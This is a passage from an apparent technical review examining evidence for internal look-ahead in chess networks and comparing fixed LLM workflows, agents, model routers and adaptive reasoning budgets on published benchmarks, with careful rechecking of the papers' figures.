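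The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's estimates bears on this claim because it plays strongly without explicit search. It scored 2299 in a tournament where Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, scored 2418 using only its network's estimates of each position and 2858 with 400 rounds of search per move. AlphaZero, an earlier program from Google DeepMind, scored 1992 without search and 2470 with it. A network can therefore play well without an outside search program, but adding one raised these two programs' ratings by 440 and 478 points.

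The network also has no record of its earlier moves. When several moves all seem certain to win, it may therefore choose a different plan each turn and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues avoided this by using Stockfish to choose among the top moves when a win was virtually certain, so their player had help from a search at least in those positions.

This evidence doesn't refute Hubinger and colleagues. Their claim was about trial-and-error training, whereas the network built by Ruoss and colleagues learned from a program that searches. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report on a rival chess network, describes that work as distilling a search-based algorithm. More importantly, the claim is about what happens inside the network, and a network that plays without a separate search program might still search internally.

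Ruoss and colleagues looked for indirect signs of internal look-ahead by varying the number of layers while keeping the parameter count the same. Each layer can build on the results of the one before, so a deeper network could in principle calculate more steps ahead. Networks with 8 layers solved 79.5% of test puzzles, compared with 54.7% for networks with 2. But those with 4 layers solved only 40.5%, and going from 16 layers to 32 brought no improvement. Depth seems to help up to a point, which is weak evidence of look-ahead.

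### Looking for future moves inside the network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network in Leela that suggests moves from a single pass over the board. They chose 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't, each with one clearly best line of play. For example, the line might be a knight sacrifice, a forced capture by the opponent and then checkmate by a rook. If the network looks ahead, it should contain information about the rook's move while it is still computing the knight's.

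The researchers altered the network's internal values for one square at a time. Changing the values for the square where the third move would land did far more damage than changing them for most other squares. At the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to lower the chance of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The researchers also found a connection that often carries information from that square back to the landing square of the first move. Removing this one connection, out of about 1.5 million comparable ones, did a lot of damage in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a similar program used on an untrained copy of the network.

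These tests show that the network uses information about future moves. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which would be closer to search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network considers several sequences of moves and processes information up to seven moves ahead. This makes a stronger case for an internal optimiser, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an objective inside the network for scoring the alternatives. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues may look ahead too, since it has a similar design and strength.

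Neither of these studies varied the range of positions used in training, so neither can show that variety caused the look-ahead. Ruoss and colleagues did train networks on different numbers of games. The larger networks began to overfit on 10,000 games, fitting the training data at the expense of new positions, but not on 100,000 or a million. But a bigger collection of games contains both more data and more variety. The regression experiments are better evidence about variety because they changed the number of tasks and the amount of data separately.

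### Finding the right move and not playing it

A network that has learned to look ahead may still not choose the winning move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move that Leela's network ranked first after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the network finally chose another move. It solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same selection criteria. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found also appeared in the failed puzzles.

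About 87% of these winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The last layers gave more weight to keeping the king safe and limiting the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values to weaken its response to threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. In a similar test on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network's score rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, but it also failed some puzzles it had solved before.

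Sandmann and colleagues think a habit of safe play suits most positions in training but causes mistakes in rare tactical ones. If so, these puzzles are among the rare cases where a response tuned to common positions overrides a calculation that fits the puzzle. The researchers made these adjustments in only one network, so other networks may fail for different reasons.

Stopping the calculation early would have solved many of these puzzles, but it would be a bad general rule. In the researchers' tournament, the full network was rated 2268, while a version that stopped one layer short was rated 1670. To benefit from stopping early, the network would need a reliable way to tell when to stop, and a design that let it. Its current design passes every position through all 15 layers, whether checkmate is one move away or the game has just begun.

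The network trained by Ruoss and colleagues runs once for each legal move, so the amount of computing it uses depends on the number of legal moves, regardless of difficulty. A hard position with three legal moves gets a tenth of the computing of an easy one with thirty. Cruz found that look-ahead in Leela's network depends heavily on the position, which suggests that the network varies how it uses its computing, although the amount is fixed.

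Search outside the network can correct many of its mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela with its usual search program and enough computation, it found the winning moves that the network alone had rejected. The researchers set the limit on how much it could search.

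## Benchmark tests of fixed workflows against language-model agents

Like Leela, language-model systems combine a trained network with code that people wrote around it. Researchers have compared workflows and agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method. The tasks range from filling in the parameters of a software function to repairing bugs in large programs. If breadth decides which design is cheaper, fixed workflows should compare best with agents on the narrowest tasks and less well as tasks get broader.

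### Function calls

The most detailed cost figures are for the narrowest tasks. Trooskens and colleagues tested their compiled programs, which broke even after about 17 uses, on 400 items from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. They compared the programs with a single model call per request and with LangChain and AutoGen, two frameworks for building agents. Every system used Claude Opus 4.5.

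| System | Tokens to build | Tokens per use | Total after 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | 9,600 | 0 | 9,600 |
| Single model call | 0 | 552 | 552,000 |
| LangChain | 0 | 740 | 740,000 |
| AutoGen | 0 | 805 | 805,000 |

The saving from compiling assumes that a task repeats, so the result depends on what counts as a use. A compiled program runs without a language model, so it can't interpret a request in new words. The researchers report that 16 of 400 compilations failed, which suggests that each item got its own program. If so, the break-even count applies to one request that comes back 17 times, perhaps with different values, and not to 17 different requests. Running each of the 400 items once would take 3.84 million tokens with compiled programs and 220,800 with direct calls.

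The 96% completion rate is the share of items for which the model wrote a correct program. All 400 programs ran without errors, and the researchers found the 16 incorrect ones only by comparing their output with reference answers. A business without reference answers would have deployed those 16, and they would have returned wrong values every time.

Trooskens and colleagues also estimate that a million uses a month would cost $22,000 with the direct model and $555 with the compiled program, including $500 for servers in each case. They assume prices of $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, but Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25. At those lower prices, the monthly bills would be about $7,700 and $520, making the direct model 15 times as expensive rather than 40. The break-even count would not change because it is measured in tokens. The $55 that the compiled program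 costs beyond servers is puzzling, since writing one program would cost less than a dollar even at the higher prices. The estimate may cover writing many programs.

Trooskens, Sharma and three of their seven co-authors work at XY.AI Labs. Their paper predicts that compiling will become the usual approach for high-volume work. They have released their test materials, but report that nobody has yet used their evaluation method on another system.

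### Invoices

The invoice test used the same model on messier material. Trooskens and colleagues tested both the workflow described earlier and a version with no language model, which found each field by matching patterns in the text.

| System | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.0006 s |
| Fixed steps with model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 s |
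| Single model call | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 s |
| LangChain | 80.0% | 75.6% | 6.2 s |
| AutoGen | 77.8% | 78.9% | 13.7 s |

Pattern matching found only about one in ten customer names and currency amounts, because their position and wording differ between vendors. According to the paper's text, pattern matching scored 80 percentage points lower on key fields, but the scores in the table differ by 59.7 points. The fixed workflow matched the direct model on key fields and did better on line items, the rows that list each product on an invoice.

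The workflow's speed advantage is less certain than its median time of 2.7 seconds suggests. Its average was 10.3 seconds because about a tenth of the invoices needed retries, one of which took three minutes. The workflow still calls the model for each extraction step, and the researchers give no token counts for invoices, so equal accuracy doesn't show that the workflow was cheaper.

Neither test gives the system much choice of steps. Trooskens and colleagues avoided benchmarks designed for agents so that they could compare tidy inputs with messy ones. They recommend agents for work where the system must discover the steps as it goes, but they didn't test any such work.

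### Customs codes

The inputs to customs classification are far more varied. Importers must give each product a code from the Harmonized System, an international list of several thousand six-digit categories, and the code determines the duty. Rules about material, form and function can conflict, and notes in one chapter of the list can require a product to be classified in another.

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow with six fixed stages. The first extracts the product's material, form and purpose, and the second retrieves about forty possible four-digit headings. The third cuts these to about ten by comparing them with the product. The fourth loads the legal notes for those headings and keeps three. The last two choose six-digit codes and rank them, quoting the rules that apply. The model makes the judgments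 within each stage but can't skip, repeat or reorder the stages.

The fourth stage matters for products such as self-adhesive plastic film for phone screens. A model working alone often recognises the material and picks "other articles of plastics", but the list has a more specific heading for this film, and specific headings take priority. The workflow finds this heading because it always loads the relevant notes.

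On 632 products from an online marketplace, the workflow's first choice was right 75.0% of the time at four digits and 64.2% at six. The best agent in an earlier test on these products scored 46.8%, but that test required all ten digits. Zhang and colleagues didn't run an agent on their own model, so the two scores don't show which design is better.

Some of the benchmark's answers may also be wrong. For a phone film like the one above, the benchmark gives the general category and marks the workflow's more specific answer as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues had a language model and then a customs expert review all 226 six-digit disagreements. They judged the workflow's answer better supported in 96 cases, the benchmark's better supported in 34, and either answer reasonable in 83. The other 13 had faulty data. They report that crediting the 96 and the 13 would raise accuracy to about 85.8%,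 but by their own counts the result is 515 out of 632, or 81.5%. The review covered only answers that the benchmark had marked wrong, so it couldn't find wrong answers that had been marked correct.

This task is narrower than it sounds by the definition of variety used so far, because the products come from 27 chapters of the list but all go through the same six stages. Drift is also manageable, since China revises its tariff about once a year and publishes the changes, and the builders then update only the affected chapters. Customs offices worldwide process more than a billion declarations a year, so the building cost per declaration could be very low, though Zhang and colleagues don't report the building cost.

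A fixed workflow might also save money by working with a smaller model. When the researchers replaced their main model with a much smaller one, the two models gave the same four-digit code 84.2% of the time. Both models could give the same wrong code, though, and the researchers don't report the smaller model's score against the benchmark.

### Customer service and travel plans

In customer service and travel planning, the right next step depends more on what has happened so far. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested a design for such tasks in which a developer writes the procedure, including its branches, as code and the model handles only limited subtasks. The paper's widely quoted scores come from different versions of the paper and different benchmarks.

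The original version, from August 2025, used τ-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an airline or a shop for help and the system must follow written policies. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the coded workflow completed 77.0% of the shop tasks and 56.0% of the airline tasks. When the same model chose its own function calls, it completed 69.2% of the shop tasks and 46.0% of the airline tasks. Qiu and colleagues report that the workflow led by 10.1 points on average, but these scores average 66.5% for the workflow and 57.6% for the self-directed model, a lead of 8.9 points.

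They attribute most of the gain to one step, in which the code compares the model's proposed action with the policies and prompts the model to reconsider. This is plausible, since a model can lose track of a refund rule during a long conversation. But the test that added components one at a time may have used more than one model, although the paper says it used only one. Its starting scores are identical to GPT-4o's in the main results, and the next configuration's scores are identical to Claude 3 Sonnet's. Some of the improvement may therefore come from switching to a stronger model. An agent that chooses its own steps could also use such a check.

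On the TravelPlanner benchmark, a system must produce an itinerary that meets the traveller's budget and dates and obeys common sense, for instance by not booking a restaurant in the wrong city. A plan passes only if it satisfies every requirement. In the current version of the paper, with Claude Sonnet 4, Qiu and colleagues' workflow passed 35.56% of the time, compared with 18.00% for a system called ATLAS and 10.40% for ReAct, a standard agent design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

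*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is itself a fairly fixed workflow. It uses separate model calls to search for options, list the constraints, write a plan and check it. If the checker finds that no valid plan is possible, another call identifies the missing information and the system searches again. The comparison between 35.56% and 18.00% is therefore between a stricter workflow and a looser one, while ReAct is closer to an agent.

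It is also unclear which tasks Qiu and colleagues used. According to their results table, the scores come from TravelPlanner's 1,000 test tasks, but 35.56% of 1,000 isn't a whole number. That score matches 64 out of 180, and the benchmark has a separate validation set of 180 tasks. Two other scores in the table also correspond to whole numbers out of 180. The choice of set matters because ATLAS scores differently on each.

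| Model | Qiu and colleagues' workflow | ATLAS, test set | ATLAS, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.56% | 18.00% | 23.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.00% | 35.00% | 44.44% |

If the stricter workflow was run on the validation set, its lead with Claude is 12.2 points rather than 17.6, and with Gemini it trails by 4.4 points instead of leading by 5. The strict design may therefore help a model that is poor at this kind of planning more than one that is good at it.

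Choi and colleagues also tested ATLAS with live web searches and travellers who changed their requirements during the conversation. ATLAS passed 84% of the time, compared with 59% for ReAct and 27% for a single model handling everything. Such changes are a small form of drift, and a system with fixed roles coped with them because its builders had included a step for gathering new information.

The pass rates don't account for the human effort of writing such workflows. Qiu and colleagues describe procedures 87 to 332 lines long. Of 53 workflows written within their company, more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of discussion between a person and an AI assistant. In the remaining cases, the procedure needed a new kind of branching or the business rules contradicted each other. The researchers don't report the hours or tokens used, so there is no way to calculate a break-even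 count.

### Changing a workflow as it runs

Some systems start with an agent and fix only the parts that turn out not to need a decision.

Ren and Wang (2026), in *AgentPRO*, did this for agents in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Spotify. Their baseline agent writes a plan, then writes code for each stage, reading the results as it goes. Every call to the model resends the instructions and a growing record of earlier results, so even a simple task is expensive. In one example, the agent must find a user's four most-played R&B songs. Its plan has seven stages, three of which collect the user's songs, albums and playlists.

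Ren and Wang borrow their methods from compilers, which turn source code into efficient instructions. The methods differ in when the information they need becomes available.

- Just-in-time changes happen after the agent has made its plan. The three collection stages don't depend on one another's results, so the model can write the code for all of them in one request instead of three.
- Adaptive changes happen after the model has written code but before the code runs. If the code would look up songs in a playlist that the system has already downloaded, the system uses its existing copy.
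- Profile-guided changes use records of earlier runs. Two previous runs of the song task had needed the same six app functions, so the next run starts with their names instead of searching the whole catalogue.

Each change has a guard, a check that must succeed before the change takes effect. The system combines the collection stages only if it is logged in and has up-to-date descriptions of the functions. It reuses a playlist only if the data are current and the code needs nothing except the song identifiers. If a check fails, the agent continues without the change. Guards are a practical way to handle the wrong matches that can make a stored procedure more expensive than run-time work, but they cover only conditions that somebody thought to check.

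Ren and Wang ran the song task ten times with each version, and every run succeeded.

| Version | Median tokens per run |
|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 21,071 |
| With just-in-time changes | 17,419 |
| With adaptive changes as well | 17,336 |
| With a profile as well | 12,920 |

The adaptive changes saved almost no tokens because the model had already written the unnecessary code. The profile saved about 4,400 tokens a run but took 24,815 tokens to collect, so it would break even after six runs of this task.

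The larger test covered 115 tasks, which Ren and Wang picked because the baseline had solved them on its first attempt at a set of 168. The baseline therefore has a perfect score, but it might have failed some of these tasks on a second attempt. The automatic version of the system, which had no usable profile, completed 110 of them and reduced average token use by 41.85%, from about 180,000 to 105,000. The baseline also ran on an earlier version of the test software, so the comparison isn't exact.

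On tasks that every version completed, nearly all the tokens saved were input tokens, and the most common change was to remove irrelevant examples from the model's instructions. Developers could do the same for an agent that still made all its own decisions, so most of the saving didn't come from taking decisions away from the model.

In a separate set of runs, Ren and Wang built a profile from earlier runs, mostly of the same 115 tasks. Building it took 35.1 million tokens, and they calculate that using it would save that many after about 462 runs. They attribute the whole saving of about 76,000 tokens a run over the baseline to the profile, but the version with just-in-time and adaptive changes and no profile had already saved about 72,000. The profile itself saved only roughly 3,900 tokens a run, so it would need about 8,900 runs, or 78 for each task, to save as many tokens as it took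 to build. That figure is uncertain because the two versions ran at different times, and the version with the profile also completed slightly more tasks.

The profile therefore took 78 runs per task to break even on the larger set, compared with six on the song task. The difference seems to come from variety, though the profiles also contained different information. The break-even point also depends on which tokens are counted. Nearly 34 million of the 35.1 million tokens went on the earlier runs, which a business would have made anyway to get its work done. If it counted only the remaining 1.1 million, the profile would break even after about 290 runs in total, or two or three per task.

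In one version that Ren and Wang tested, the 6.4% of attempts that failed used 15.3% of all the tokens. On a task that required the agent to find money for a payment, two versions failed, but one used 1.1 million tokens looking for funds while the other gave up after 141,000.

The researchers also trained a program to choose the best combination of changes for each task. It used 2.5% more tokens than a single fixed combination and completed three fewer runs out of 345. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026) addresses the related problem of adapting workflows to the query.

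### Software repair and other open-ended work

A fixed workflow called Agentless did well at software repair in 2024. It finds the code that probably contains the fault, writes a repair and then tests it, always in that order. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, this was more effective than letting an agent plan dynamically. A bug can be anywhere in a program and may need almost any kind of change, which ought to favour agents, but finding, changing and testing code is a sensible sequence for most bugs.

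An agent's success depends on how well its model chooses each step, so better models may have narrowed or reversed the gap since this 2024 result. A fair test would use the same current model in both designs, because an agent with a new model can easily beat a workflow with an old one.

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) provides indirect evidence about less predictable office work. It tested an agent on 12 financial tasks, both with brief, vague instructions and with instructions that specified file locations and data formats. The detailed instructions improved accuracy on most tasks, at a similar cost. But they gave the agent more information as well as less freedom, so the test can't separate the two effects.

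*FDABench* (2025) compares four ways of organising data analysis, using 12 models and three levels of difficulty. The planning design was the most economical but did much worse on hard tasks. Tool-use designs kept high success rates at every level, and multi-agent designs were also robust. These results fit the case for run-time self-direction if the planning design commits to its steps before seeing any results. However, hard questions aren't necessarily unusual, and a thousand equally hard ones might all need the same steps.

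### Comparing the tests by breadth

The table arranges the main tests roughly from narrow to broad.

| Task | What varies | More fixed design | Less fixed design | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (Trooskens and colleagues) | Almost nothing, if one request repeats | 96% completed, no tokens per use | 552 tokens per use | Yes |
| Invoices (Trooskens and colleagues) | Layout and wording | 80.0% of key fields | 80.0% of key fields | Yes |
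| Customs codes (Zhang and colleagues) | Products and the rules that apply | 64.2% at six digits | No comparable test | – |
| Customer service (Qiu and colleagues) | Requests and the course of the conversation | 66.5% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Travel plans (Qiu and colleagues) | Requirements and available options | 35.56% | 18.00% or 23.33% | Yes |
| App tasks (Ren and Wang) | Apps and the steps needed | 110 of 115, 105,000 tokens | 115 of 115 (by selection), 180,000 tokens | Yes, on different software versions |

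Fixed designs do as well as agents on invoices and better on customer service and, with Claude, on travel plans, so their relative performance doesn't decline as the tasks get broader. This counts against the simple claim that any task with varied inputs favours an agent. But somebody could write down a useful order of steps for every task in the table except perhaps the app tasks, where the system kept an agent and changed only parts of its work. The researchers also chose tasks that suited their designs, and in every row they tested a system they had built themselves.

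The table mostly compares accuracy. Only Trooskens et al. and Ren and Wang calculate break-even counts, and their figures exclude the time people spent on building and checking.

None of these studies varied breadth alone while keeping the model the same. Trooskens and colleagues used one model for function calls and invoices, but the two tasks are scored differently and neither requires an agent to choose its steps. Qiu and colleagues also tested one model on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, text-based simulations of household chores and school science. Their comparison is probably the closest to a test of breadth, but the simulations differ in many other ways. *FDABench* varied difficulty, and the wealth-management test varied the instructions.

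A direct test could run one model with one set of tools on two streams of 1,000 tasks, one with 10 types of task and the other with 100, and count every token used to build each system, run it and correct its mistakes. If the tasks were spread evenly across about 57 types, Trooskens and colleagues' token counts imply that writing a separate program for each type would use as many tokens as calling the model directly for each task.

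With agents, the tie would come much later if programs still took as few tokens to write, because each agent run uses so many more. Ren and Wang's baseline agent averaged 180,000 tokens per task. A working 9,600-token program that replaced it would save tokens on its first use, so even a stream of 1,000 different types would favour programs. However, a program that can replace a long agent run is likely to be much harder to write, and for some tasks nobody could write one before seeing the intermediate results. Whether broader work favours agents therefore depends on whether the cost of writing a procedure rises faster than the cost of the agent run it replaces.

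## Benchmark tests of models that set their own computing budget

A system can also keep its steps fixed and decide only how much computing each task gets, or which model or workflow handles it. These decisions are easier to test fairly than a choice of steps, because researchers can hold the total amount of computing constant. They should compare the adaptive system with the best fixed budget that uses the same amount of computing on average. Suppose a model learns to answer questions with 150 tokens of reasoning instead of 220 and gets just as many right. It may have learned to recognise easy questions, or 220 tokens may have been too many for every question, in which case a flat limit of 150 would have worked equally well.

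### Choosing a model for each query

A router is a separate program that picks a language model for each query before any model generates an answer. It first converts the query's text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. It then uses records of earlier queries to predict how likely each model is to answer correctly, and sometimes lowers a model's score for its price. It sends the query to the model with the best score, much as SATzilla picked a solver for each formula.

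*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten routing methods on 21 datasets with a pool of 33 models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores.

| How the model is chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.01 |
| Best router | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, picked in hindsight | 73.10 |
| Best model for each question, picked in hindsight | 91.64 |

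The best router scored 3.9 points higher than the best single model, about a sixth of the gain possible with perfect routing. These scores don't account for price, so the gain at equal cost could be smaller or larger. Several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports the same pattern among 21 routers on five benchmarks. More training data, larger text encoders and further tuning raised accuracy by only 1.24 percentage points on average. The paper argues that this is because routers learn which models are good in general but can't predict from a query's text which ones will succeed on a particular hard question. It suggests giving the router evidence from a first attempt.

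A much simpler method, assigning one model to each type of task in advance, may capture most of the available gain. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 294 questions covering seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran every question twice with identical settings and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. The best single model got 245 questions right, and other models correctly answered 29 of the questions it missed. Assigning models by task type recovered 21 of those 29. Assigning them by language as well recovered two more, which left six for a router that examines individual questions.

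The table of assignments that Lee adopted got 262 questions right at $3.33 per run, while the best single model cost $7.69. The table is a fixed procedure because the choice of model depends only on a label. But Lee chose and scored the assignments on the same questions, so they would probably do worse on new ones. Each task type also came from a single dataset. The test doesn't show how well the best single model available for $3.33 per run would have done. It might have come close, since the top two models were never more than eight questions apart under Lee's scoring rules.

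Small routing gains can also be noise. Between Lee's two runs, 5.4% of the individual scores changed although nothing in the set-up had.

Routing, like choosing a solver, helps only if the best option differs from case to case. In *LLMRank* (2025), an ideal router would pick the same cheap model for 99.61% of the items in Abstract2Title, a simple and narrow task. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it would pick its most-used model for only 29% of the items.

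### Choosing a workflow for each query

*CB-Orchestrator*, published in October 2026, applies the same idea to workflows and treats the choice as a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler who pulls one machine's arm learns only what that machine pays. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner also gets a description of each case before choosing, and it has to balance options that have done well on similar cases against options it has hardly tried.

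The system first has a language model write workflows for a set of training problems and revise the ones that fail. This produced pools of 31 to 81 workflows. The system then runs up to 1,200 trials. In each trial, a small neural network predicts how likely each workflow is to solve the problem, and the system adds a bonus for combinations of problem and workflow unlike those it has tried. It runs the workflow with the highest total, records success or failure, and retrains the network every 25 trials. After training, the system drops the bonus and uses the workflow with the highest predicted chance of success.

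On 486 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model, this adaptive approach solved 53.87% and used 2.30 million tokens. AFlow, which searches for a single fixed workflow to use on a whole benchmark, solved 51.28% and used 4.66 million.

The researchers did not directly test the best single workflow in CB-Orchestrator's own pool, which would be a closer rival, but they did test a simpler bandit that ended up using one workflow for every query. It solved 52.59% of problems on MATH and 82.11% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 53.87% and 84.05% for the full system. Choosing a workflow separately for each query therefore solved about six more problems on each benchmark. Picking workflows at random solved 47.99% on MATH, so finding one good workflow accounted for nearly four-fifths of the full system's improvement over random selection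 on that benchmark, but only a fifth on MBPP.

The results are mixed on whether broader work favours adaptive choice. CB-Orchestrator beat the best system with a fixed design by 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points on the maths and programming benchmarks, and by 4.4 points on GAIA, which mixes web searches, documents and calculations. But on GAIA's hardest level, which has the longest tasks, it solved 5.3%, while TapeAgent, a fixed system, solved 10.2%.

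Its results on unfamiliar problems were also uneven. When the researchers moved a selector and its workflows from GSM8K to MATH without retraining, the score was only a quarter of a point lower than with training on MATH itself. When they moved them from MATH to GSM8K, the score fell from 93.19% to 89.72%, below three rival systems transferred the same way. Both benchmarks consist of maths problems, so this was a fairly easy test.

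### Training a model to ration its reasoning

A model can also control the length of its own reasoning without a separate program to choose for it. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a training method on the value of computation. Their reward for a passage of reasoning is

reward = ln(probability of the right answer with the reasoning) − ln(probability without it) − price × length

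Suppose the length penalty for a passage is 0.5. If the reasoning raises the model's probability of the right answer from 10% to 80%, the natural logarithm of that probability rises by 2.08, and subtracting the penalty gives a reward of 1.58. If the reasoning raises the probability from 80% to 90%, the logarithm rises by only 0.12 and the reward is −0.38.

For each training question, the model writes four passages of reasoning. The method keeps those with above-average rewards and trains the model to write more like them, for five rounds. Afterwards the model has learned to reason briefly on some kinds of question and at length on others, without calculating the value of each step as it works. This learned habit is one of the ready-made stopping rules that bounded optimality allows.

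De Sabbata and colleagues compared the method with STaR, an older method that trains models on any reasoning that reaches the right answer, regardless of the reasoning's length. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, average output fell from 223 tokens under STaR to 171, and accuracy rose from 47.4% to 50.1%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, output fell from 215 tokens to 146, and accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.5%.

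To find out whether the models were adapting or just writing less, the researchers split the questions by whether the untrained model could answer them without reasoning.

| Model and method | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, STaR | 195 | 128 | 34.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, new method | 145 | 72 | 50.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, STaR | 202 | 129.5 | 35.9% |
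| 8 billion parameters, new method | 139 | 89 | 36.0% |

The smaller model became more selective. The larger one shortened its reasoning by about the same proportion on hard and easy questions, so a general habit of brevity could explain the reduction just as well. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of the smaller model wasted tokens on easy questions, averaging 221 on them and 222 on hard ones.

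On an unfamiliar general-knowledge test, the new method still cut output by 28% to 36%. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.5% and the larger model's fell from 40.2% to 36.4%, although the margins of error overlap in both cases. None of these comparisons includes a fixed length limit that uses the same amount of computing on average, so they can't show how much the adapting helped.

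Later methods often control the length of a model's reasoning from outside, so the model doesn't choose its own budget. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes s1, which cuts reasoning off at a set budget or extends it by inserting the word "Wait", and LCPO, which trains a model to keep to a length the user specifies. According to the survey, adaptive controllers can reduce average computation when tasks vary in difficulty, but only if they have informative estimates of difficulty or uncertainty.

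### Stopping when the answer is settled

A stopping rule can make such an estimate from the work done so far. Suppose a system asks a model the same question up to nine times and takes the most common answer. If the first five answers agree, the other four can't change the result, so the system can stop there and save 44% of the computing.

Stopping after three matching answers out of a planned nine would cut the number of answers by two-thirds, but a rival answer could still have won by appearing in at least five of the remaining six. If each further answer has a one-in-five chance of being the rival, this happens about once in 600 cases. If the model is equally likely to give either answer, it happens in 11% of cases. Setting a cautious rule therefore requires an estimate of how often three matching answers are a coincidence. Agreement also doesn't show that an answer is correct, though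 more votes wouldn't help if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

Disagreement among a model's answers can also help decide where to use the computing that early stopping saves. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) tests a method that samples some answers to each question, measures how much they disagree, and distributes the remaining samples accordingly. Across five models and five kinds of reasoning task, the method raised accuracy by up to 2.3% on average and up to 5.5% on individual benchmarks, compared with dividing the same total budget equally among questions. Most of the gain came at budgets of four to eight samples per question.

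### Why the hardest questions shouldn't always get the most

It seems natural to give more attempts to harder questions. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found at least 13 published methods that do so, and argues that the rule fails when many questions are close to hopeless. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and k attempts have already been assigned, the chance that one more will make the difference is

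p × (1 − p)ᵏ

Of three questions that differ in difficulty, a fifth attempt helps most on the one of middling difficulty. The chance that the fifth attempt is the first to succeed is 6.6% if each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success, compared with 3.1% if the chance is 1 in 2 and 0.1% if it is 1 in 1,000.

Bae tested the rule with stored answers from open models and compared it with giving every problem 16 attempts. The version in the table gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. A problem with p = 0.5 gets 5 attempts, one with p = 0.1 gets 29, and a nearly impossible one reaches the cap.

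| Test and model | Average success per attempt | Gain from ideal allocation | Share of that gain the rule captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 points | 2% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% |

The rule failed on the hard tests because it spent the computing budget on the wrong problems. Poor prediction can't explain the failure, since the rule used each problem's true success rate. On GSM8K it worked well, but there was little room for improvement.

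*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a program to set computing budgets for DeepSeek-V3 on MATH problems, under a limit on the average computing used per question. The program's budgets closely followed the ideal allocation, which gave most of the extra computing to questions of medium difficulty. With an average limit of 1.2 units per question, even the ideal allocation gave almost every question just one unit.

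### Predicting difficulty on new questions

In practice, nobody knows the true success rates. Bae also tested systems with a checker, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, which let them drop each problem once they solved it. A simple fixed rule cycled through the unsolved problems. The adaptive methods started with an estimate of each problem's difficulty and updated it after every failure.

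With records of how a related model had done on the same problems, the adaptive method that Bae recommends raised Pythia-1.4B's share of solved MATH problems from 14.1% to 26.6% at the same total number of attempts. Without information about individual problems, no adaptive method beat taking turns by more than 0.3 points. The next table shows how much other sources of information helped on the hardest tests. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put the problems in exactly the right order, and 0 means their order is no better than a random one.

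| Source of the estimate | Rank correlation with true success rates | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical analysis of the problem's text | 0.05 to 0.23 | None, or a loss |
| Strong language models reading the problem | 0.36 to 0.58 | −0.1 to +1.7 points |
| Sixteen trial attempts by a smaller model | – | −4.2 to −1.7 points |
| Past runs of a related model on the same problems | 0.69 to 0.93 | +3.4 to +13.7 points |

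The trial attempts came out of the same budget, so the check used more computation than it saved. For the recommended method, the break-even correlation was between 0.3 and 0.4. The language models' ratings predicted difficulty better for strong models than for weak ones, which had the most to gain.

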